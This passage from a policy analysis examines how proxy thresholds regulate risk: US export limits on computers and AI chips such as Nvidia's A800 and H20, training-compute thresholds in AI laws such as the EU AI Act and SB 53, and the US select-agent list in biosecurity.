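Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Clusters also performed poorly on problems that require processors to constantly exchange results. The MTOPS rating reflected none of these limits because it depended almost entirely on processor speed and left out memory access and the connections between parts. Even for single machines, experts who met in 1997 found that actual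 performance differed from the rating by up to a factor of two.

Raising or lowering the limit could not solve the problem. A limit low enough to catch the parts of a cluster would have covered ordinary desktop computers, while a limit of 70,000 would have let tier 3 countries buy finished supercomputers more powerful than any the rule had allowed before. The Commerce Department's advisers looked at three alternative measures and found that none dealt with clusters.

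In 2002 the Bush administration relaxed the rule, raising the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. IT World Canada reported that the administration cited clusters and new 32-processor computers as reasons. GAO again found the increase inadequately justified.

### Notice to Congress

Congress had tried to slow these increases. A defence act for 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within 10 days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60.

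The wait lengthened the revision lag, the time between the event that shows a rule is out of date and its revision taking effect. In August 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. The industry expected to start selling four-processor machines of about 24,000 MTOPS that autumn. An exporter could send one to India without a licence but still had to give notice, although officials already regarded exports of such machines as impossible to control.

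In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance. The new measure counted only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that much scientific simulation needs. It multiplied the result by 0.3 for ordinary processors and by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers. A limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations a second) therefore allowed 2.5 teraflops from ordinary processors but only 0.83 from vector ones. This took better account of how a machine was built, but it still measured individual systems, so a buyer could still assemble a cluster from parts below the limit.

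### The 2022 limit and the chips made to fit it

A chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic is also a poor measure of its usefulness for AI. Developers can train neural networks with much less precise numbers, usually of 16 or 8 bits. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones.

In October 2022 BIS introduced performance thresholds for AI chips. The threat model was now China's use of AI and supercomputers to modernise its military, according to staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory subject to the rules. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, excluding its connection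 to memory.

The second condition reflected how developers train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips that must constantly share results, so slow connections leave chips idle. BIS also addressed clusters in a separate provision, which restricted chips for any supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet.

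The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by falling short on either. Nvidia made the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and later the H800, a similarly slowed version of its newer H100. Nvidia had no technical reason to slow the connections on a finished design, so this was evasion rather than a case of the rule going out of date.

The A800's specifications show how the October 2023 revision responded:

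1. **Processing.** The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. This is above the 2022 limit of 4,800.
2. **Connections.** It exchanges data with other Nvidia chips at 400 gigabytes a second, plus 64 over its standard connection to the rest of the computer. The total of 464 is below 600, so under the 2022 rule it needed no licence.
3. **Total processing performance (TPP).** The 2023 rule kept the processing calculation under this name and dropped the condition on connections. At 4,992, the A800 now needed a licence.
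4. **Performance density.** The 2023 rule also divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A800's area is 826, and 4,992 / 826 = 6.04. A density of 5.92 or more requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600.

The density limit was meant to stop manufacturers from dividing a banned chip into smaller legal ones. A chip with half the A800's area and half its speed would have a TPP of 2,496, below 4,800, but the same density of 6.04, so it would still need a licence. A second band covered slower data-centre chips, which exporters could send to China if they gave BIS 25 days' notice and it did not object, much like the notices for computers in 1998. This band began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of low density and at 1,600 for those with a density of 3.2 or more.

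The revision also covered a gaming product, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon offered Chinese buyers a version with fewer working parts and a TPP of about 4,700.

### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the second band's limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Because the 2023 rule had dropped the condition on connections, the H20 could have the full 900 gigabytes a second of the H100. Neither rule limited how fast a chip could read its own memory. Manufacturers' specifications, rounded, give this comparison:

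| Chip | TPP | Connections between chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 900 | 6,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance but 19% more memory bandwidth. It is much weaker for training but can be slightly better for inference.

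A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, an H20 reads all 70 gigabytes in 17.5 milliseconds, while an H100 needs 21. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 less than half a millisecond, so its slower processing hardly matters.

The advantage shrinks as a chip serves more people, because it can read the weights once and use them for every user's next token. On these ideal figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20, compared with nearly 300 on the H100. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip also has to read each user's earlier text from memory.

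The H20 was another product designed around a limit, but evasion was only part of the reason its memory bandwidth mattered. Developers everywhere were making more use of inference, which would have exposed the gap in the rules even if Nvidia had never designed a chip for China. BIS had meanwhile noticed the value of fast memory, and in December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits beside the processor in AI chips. The restriction covered only memory sold as a separate product, so a Chinese company could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it attached.

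### From refusal to licensing

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Three months later the administration reversed its position and assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under the new licences.

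President Trump went further on December 8, announcing that companies could sell China Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. Under the revision, BIS considers applications for China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, though the same chips still need a licence. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

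BIS had set a numerical limit on memory bandwidth, which the 2022 and 2023 tests had left out. But the new limits are just above the MI325X's TPP of 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, which suggests that officials set them to fit particular products. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

The rule also requires that the chip already have been on sale in the United States and that exports not delay American orders. Total exports of a model to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The buyer must screen its own customers and may not give military users remote access. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

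The law firm Covington (2026) notes that BIS still refuses by default requests to send the same chips to China from a third country. It also notes that the president imposed a 25% import duty on similar chips the day before the rule took effect. Together with the US testing requirement, the duty lets the government collect its share on chips made abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the change as an adjustment to new technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the announcement that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen American technology. Newer chips had made the H200 less exceptional, but the decision also depended on how the government weighed sales against security, as it had with encryption. An official who wanted China to have as little computing as possible would not have raised the limit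 just because Americans had faster chips.

Congress again sought some control over the process. On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block AI chip exports to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The 1998 act had required only notice and a justification.

For months the licences had little effect. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was restricting the chips too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence, but most of those had to stay outside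 mainland China.

The approvals covered far more chips than the early deliveries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), released on November 19, counted requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government granted the approvals within six months. Mast wants tighter controls and chose to publish the figures, but they come from the licence applications.

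### Renting the chips

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips. The limits were based on the assumption that chips and their users would be in the same country.

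On November 19, 2026, BIS extended its licensing rules to such data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

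The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts many sales to American-owned companies. It formally repeals most of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered some models' weights and that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

The rule adds up the chips, which deals with the problem that made MTOPS fail. It also counts data centres together if they operate as one system over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing a system between two buildings. The rule may still leave a gap for inference. Training one model at several sites requires linking them, but a customer that only runs a finished model can put separate copies in unconnected data centres, each below the limit.

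The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the growth of cloud computing as the reason for the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the scandal may explain the timing better than cloud growth does. Companies can comment until January 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold.

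### Too late, or late enough?

The dates support the criticism that each revision came too late. Nvidia sold its chips with slower connections to China for about a year before the 2023 rule stopped it, and then sold the H20 for more than a year before the April 2025 halt. The limits on remote access came four years after the first limits on chips. A late revision also doesn't recover the chips companies have already bought. In December 2024, more than a year after BIS restricted the H800, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it reported training on 2,048 of those chips.

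Asia Society argues more broadly that fixed technical limits fall behind the market and that the controls push China to invest in its own chips. It describes one alternative, a sliding scale that moves the limits as the best chips improve. The MTOPS limits moved in much the same way after 1999 but still failed, because nobody had settled which military uses they were supposed to prevent.

Supporters of the controls reply that a limit can have gaps and still slow an adversary down. After a classified briefing, the chairmen of two House committees said in a House Intelligence Committee statement that the controls had strengthened America's advantage in AI, though they also complained of smuggling and remote access. Outsiders cannot check the briefing, and both chairmen favour tighter controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, provided better evidence in 2024, when he told an interviewer that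 the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. The H20's specifications also suggest that the controls slow developers down. A developer that trains models on H20s needs between six and seven to match the processing performance of one H100, and has to house and power them all.

The case for delay is therefore stronger for training than for inference, and stronger after October 2023 than before. The H800 kept the H100's full processing performance, and skilled engineers could work around its slower connections. The H20 lost most of that performance but was no slower at inference for small numbers of users. China's own import restrictions complicate both sides' arguments by making it hard to tell how much computing Chinese companies lack because of American policy. Nvidia and AMD's requests to sell 3.4 million chips suggest large unmet demand, but companies can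 ask for licences to sell more than their customers will be allowed to import.

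## Training-compute thresholds

Several AI laws impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of arithmetic operations, whereas chip limits apply to hardware before anyone has trained a model on it. The first of these thresholds date from 2023. At the time, the main training run accounted for 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

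### What each threshold sets off

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties apply since August 2025 |
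| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, set by decree | Assess and reduce risks, monitor for incidents | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A provider whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. SB 53 has no such flexibility about compute, but it requires only developers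 with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks.

All five rules share a threat model in which a few rich companies build the most capable AI, each company's largest training run produces its most dangerous model, and the government can step in because such a run is expensive and takes months to prepare. Heim and Koessler explain that the two original thresholds were meant to catch different sets of models. The American threshold was higher than any known model had reached, so that officials would hear about the next generation before it arrived. The European one also covered the best models of the day.

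The American threshold was never properly tested, because the first publicly known model to exceed it came out after President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025. That model was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later.

The order's lower threshold, for biology, rested on weaker evidence. Specialised biological models need about 100 times less compute than general ones, so a threshold has to be low to cover any of them. But Heim and Koessler were unsure that compute was the right measure, because data quality matters much more for these models and there is little research on whether more compute reliably improves them. A low threshold also covers many more developers, including some very unlike the rich companies in the threat model.

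### Counting the operations

For most language models, one line of arithmetic gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token of text, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

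6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁵ in just over five weeks, or longer in practice, since chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

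Deciding which operations to count is much harder. Developers first pre-train a model by teaching it to predict text, then improve it with further training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because the later stages usually added about 1% to the compute used, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Erben and colleagues put fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B at 3.5 × 10²³ operations, or about 1% of its pre-training compute.

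A year later that advice looked dated, because DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, now recommended counting all compute used to adjust the final model's parameters or to generate training data specifically for that model. They admitted that they would probably not have foreseen the change a year earlier.

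How much compute a rule counts depends heavily on how it defines training compute. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, by having it play against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, because the program searched through many possible continuations, while learning from the move took 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed 99.8% of the compute. A definition can also lead to overcounting. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, adding the totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold, though the merged model may be hardly more capable than either original.

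The laws are closer to the later advice. Under an introductory clause of the AI Act, the compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model), as long as they happen before release. Under SB 53, the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical check on reported compute.

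### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers that probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and another 22 that might have. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023, and during 2024 developers announced about two more each month. Of the 33, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶) had estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

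Many of the other figures are rough too. Most companies don't publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated this way at 1.6 × 10²⁵, could easily be below the EU's threshold.

The number of models above the thresholds is certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure could be as low as 10 if investment in larger training runs levels off, or as high as 80 if AI proves very profitable and many companies join in. The number above 10²³ operations has already grown in a similar way. Epoch AI found only two such models from 2020 but more than 40 from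 2023, and by May 2025 it knew of at least 324 in all.

A 2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, even though it says the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, someone should have passed 2 × 10²⁷ by the summer of 2026. Either growth has slowed or companies have become more secretive, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The AI Act should eventually help outsiders identify models above the lower threshold, since Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

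### The same ability from a smaller run

Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, is on Epoch's list because its developer reported using 10²⁵ operations to train it. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is not on the list. *The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, estimates that R1's training used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third as many as Inflection-2's. Yet R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time, while Inflection-2 was long obsolete by then.

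Ordinary progress in efficiency is part of the explanation. R1's underlying model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and the formula counts only the ones in use. Better data and training methods also help. If only efficiency had changed, lawmakers could periodically revise the threshold. Epoch's researchers think the bigger problem is that developers now build models differently, so an operation at one stage can be worth far more than an operation at another.

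Their main example is reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems step by step and is rewarded for correct answers. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had this training and spent longer on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch estimates GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so o1 would come to no more than about 4.2 × 10²⁵, which is practically the same under any law that counts operations.

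The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o or how much compute it added, and some of the improvement came from the longer answers. DeepSeek's figures are firmer. An experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, over 8,000 steps of reasoning training. The training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

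More careful accounting would not help here. Erben and colleagues suggest letting developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of total training compute. This is sensible if the total only needs to be accurate to within a factor of two, but the step from GPT-4o to o1 probably falls within that 20%.

In 2025, however, Epoch found that developers were increasing the compute they used for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) found the results unimpressive. When a company uses that much, the model's total training compute rises enough to cross the threshold after all. So reasoning training undermines the rule most when a smaller developer applies a modest amount of it to a decent model, as DeepSeek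 did.

### Work done by other models

A developer can also get ability from an existing model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth, whose training had used about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch estimates. According to Epoch, current rules typically count only the compute from the student's own training run.

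Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would be absurd, because every model distilled from Behemoth would start at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including one small enough to run on a phone. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more practical. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That excludes trivial copies, but a dollar limit also goes out of date, because making the same copy costs less every year.

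Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from text written by GPT-4o, and generating that text took the equivalent of about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute. The AI Act counts compute used this way, but Executive Order 14110 did not. Erben and colleagues would exclude datasets that anyone could reuse, on the grounds that they aren't an investment in one particular model. That is reasonable accounting, but it means a developer can download data that took a great deal of compute to generate without counting any of that compute.

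Good synthetic data can greatly improve small models, at least on narrow tests. Models used to need about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With synthetic data, researchers raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% for about 2% more compute, and got 63% from a model with 125 million parameters. Small models like these are still much less flexible across subjects than large ones, so a high GSM8K score doesn't show that they are dangerous.

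Developers also train separate reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited one for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch says existing compute measures leave out reward models.

### Longer answers and better tools

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss performance gains that come after training. A reasoning model usually does better if it can write out more steps or make several attempts before it answers. Ord cites research in which using ten times as much inference compute on a task improved performance about as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute. On that basis, Ord suggests that someone with a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

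Using ten million tokens of reasoning on every question would be prohibitively expensive for a service with millions of users, but not for someone asking a single question. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Ten million tokens would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the number used to train the model. A person who wants help with one weapon needs only a few very good answers and can afford to pay for them.

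More inference eventually stops helping, and raising the plateau takes serious research. Extra inference helps most where the model can check its own work, as in mathematics and programming. Ord's 10,000-fold example illustrates what might be possible, but R1's advantage over its training compute was closer to tenfold.

Tools add to the effect. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a model run programs, read files and look things up, which makes it much better at software work without more training. Caparelli Piochi imagines a hacking agent built on a model below the thresholds. The model doesn't show dangerous abilities when tested one question at a time. But with a place to run code and a web connection, the agent can map a target, try attacks and look up newly published security flaws by calling the model hundreds of times.

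Since 2025 the leading companies have disclosed too little about their training for anyone to repeat the GPT-4o comparison on current models. The best measurements from 2026 are less direct. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The October figures from Epoch's index of cyber capabilities are more worrying for a rule about training. The best model with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Anyone who downloads a model like that can add tools and as much inference as they can pay for, without training anything.

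None of the thresholds counts any of this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the AI Act, the executive order and Britain's planned code of practice do not address inference. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models does require developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model, but only if the model is already classed as posing systemic risk. Ord suggests a possible two-part threshold of 10²⁶ operations for any model and perhaps 10²⁴ for models specially trained to use long reasoning. This would have covered R1, but it would need a legal definition of that special training, and most new models now get some.

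### Raise it or lower it?

If R1, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, can match one of the best models in the world, then the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is too high to catch every model at that level. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would fix this, but not for long. If efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model of R1's ability will take only about 4 × 10²³ operations after two years. Lowering the threshold further, towards 10²³, would bring in hundreds of models, nearly all of them much weaker than R1.

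The main argument for raising the threshold is that someone has to read the reports on every model above it. If a proper evaluation takes a team of specialists three months, a government would need six teams to keep up with two new models a month, the rate at which models passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Few governments have that many people who could do the work.

Erben and colleagues also list society's adaptation to AI as a reason to raise thresholds, and there is a little evidence of it for cyberattacks. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026, after Anthropic had released its powerful Claude Fable 5 model, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But the surveys were only three months apart, and a survey of individuals would miss an attack on a power company until it cut off their electricity. Adaptation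 is also not guaranteed, and Heim and Koessler say that if society falls behind, a threshold well below the compute used to train the best models could be justified.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute works well for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models but poorly for tracking a fixed level of ability over time. They also want the authorities to review the threshold twice a year. The Commission published the study without adopting its conclusions, and had not changed the threshold by December 2026.

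The recommendation is sound for their purpose, but it would have needed revising almost at once. Epoch's projection implies about 20 new models above 10²⁶ during 2026, or nearly two a month, the same rate at which models were passing 10²⁵ in 2024. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore delays the problem by about two years. By the start of 2027, the projected total would be 30, well above the 10 to 20 they wanted. The change also wouldn't cover R1, whose training compute is below both thresholds.

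The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models favours this reading of its purpose, but a model just behind the leaders can still be dangerous. A model that could help someone start an epidemic in 2025 can still do so in 2027, even if 30 other models are more capable by then.

### Compute as a first filter

Some critics would rather not rely on compute at all. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model.

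Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of the thresholds. They described compute as a first filter, used only to select models for a closer look and not to decide which safety measures those models finally need. The developer of a selected model then has to notify the government and test the model, and the test results determine what happens next. A company whose model turns out to be harmless could drop its precautions. Heim and Koessler read both the executive order and the AI Act as working roughly this way.

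The best argument for training-compute thresholds is still that developers can estimate compute in advance. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists. A threshold based on the number of users can't be applied until the model is released.

They also predicted that improvements after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations, and the evidence so far suggests they were about right. They thought such improvements could be worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and R1 matched o1 with about a tenth of the compute Epoch estimates for GPT-4o. To allow for this, they suggested that regulators leave a roughly tenfold safety margin. The EU left much less. Its threshold is about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators agreed on the Act. A threshold ten times lower than 10²⁵ would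 have covered R1.

But the filter argument answers only half of Hooker's complaint. Later tests can clear harmless models that the filter flags, though this takes time and money, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is never tested. The first threshold should therefore be set low, even though this produces many false alarms. A regulator with a small staff wants the opposite. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ makes the workload manageable, but it also makes the filter more likely to miss dangerous models.

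The European Commission can still designate a model that never reached the EU's threshold, but only if someone notices the model. Noticing R1 would have been easy because DeepSeek published its test scores and released the weights for download. California has no such power, so a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations remains exempt from SB 53 no matter what it can do.

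## Select-agent lists in biosecurity

Biosecurity rules mostly identify what they cover by name, rather than by numerical thresholds as AI laws do. The United States keeps a list of select agents, which are microbes and toxins that officials consider a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one needs government authorisation. The health department (HHS) lists the agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists those that threaten farming, and both departments regulate the agents that threaten both.

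The select-agent duties apply only to laboratories that hold a listed species, with some exemptions, such as for small amounts of certain toxins. The rule is easy to follow and enforce because scientists nearly always know which species they are growing, and an inspector can test a vial to check. But the species name is only a proxy for an organism's ability to cause severe disease, which is what officials care about. That ability varies between strains of the same species, and some unlisted species have it too.

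### From the mail-order customer to the colleague

In 1995 a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail order from a collection that supplied microbes to laboratories. The next year, Congress told HHS to draw up a list of dangerous agents and set rules for transferring them. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces the law to concern about how easily people could obtain such microbes. The threat model was an outsider who needed a culture from someone else, so the law tried to prevent attacks by regulating shipments. A laboratory had to register only if it sent or received a listed agent, so one that already had anthrax bacteria and never shipped any had no duties under the rule.

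In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Investigators needed to know which laboratories had the bacteria, but the government had no complete register because its rule covered only transfers. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which restricted who could have access to select agents, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which extended the controls to possession and use and required officials to review the list every two years. The threat model now included anyone who might misuse an agent, however they had got it.

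In 2008 the FBI concluded that an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legally had sent the anthrax letters. The scientist died before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, neither the transfer rules nor a register of laboratories would have prevented the attack, because the sender worked at a laboratory that could keep anthrax under both.

President Obama signed an executive order on select-agent security in July 2010, and in October 2012 the government designated 13 select agents as Tier 1. An online encyclopedia entry, *Select Agent Program*, gives four criteria for the top tier: whether the agent could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, how easily it spreads between people, how small a dose can infect someone, and whether anyone has tried to make a weapon of it. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents had to assess staff for suitability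 before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards.

The staff checks came four years after the FBI's conclusion and eleven years after the letters. That is slow, but the list of agents did not need replacing. Each time, officials had learned something about who might attack and where to stop them, so they could keep the list and change the duties that came with it.

### The price of being on the list

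Listing an organism makes it harder to study. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how much harder by comparing papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws. After the laws, more researchers and organisations took part and the number of papers rose, but funding rose much faster. Before 2002, researchers published an average of 17 anthrax papers for every $1 million of funding, and afterwards only 3, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Funding per paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* puts the increase for select-agent research at roughly two- to fivefold.

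Some of the increase probably had nothing to do with the rules. The Bush administration raised spending on these pathogens at about the same time as Congress tightened the controls, and a new laboratory can absorb grants for years before it produces many papers. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* explains that the study used *Klebsiella* bacteria as a control. This comparison can show whether microbiology in general was becoming more expensive, but it can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the sudden increase in funding, because both affected the same organisms at the same time. Still, the laws added many procedural steps and limited who could do the work, so it would be surprising if they hadn't raised the cost of research at all.

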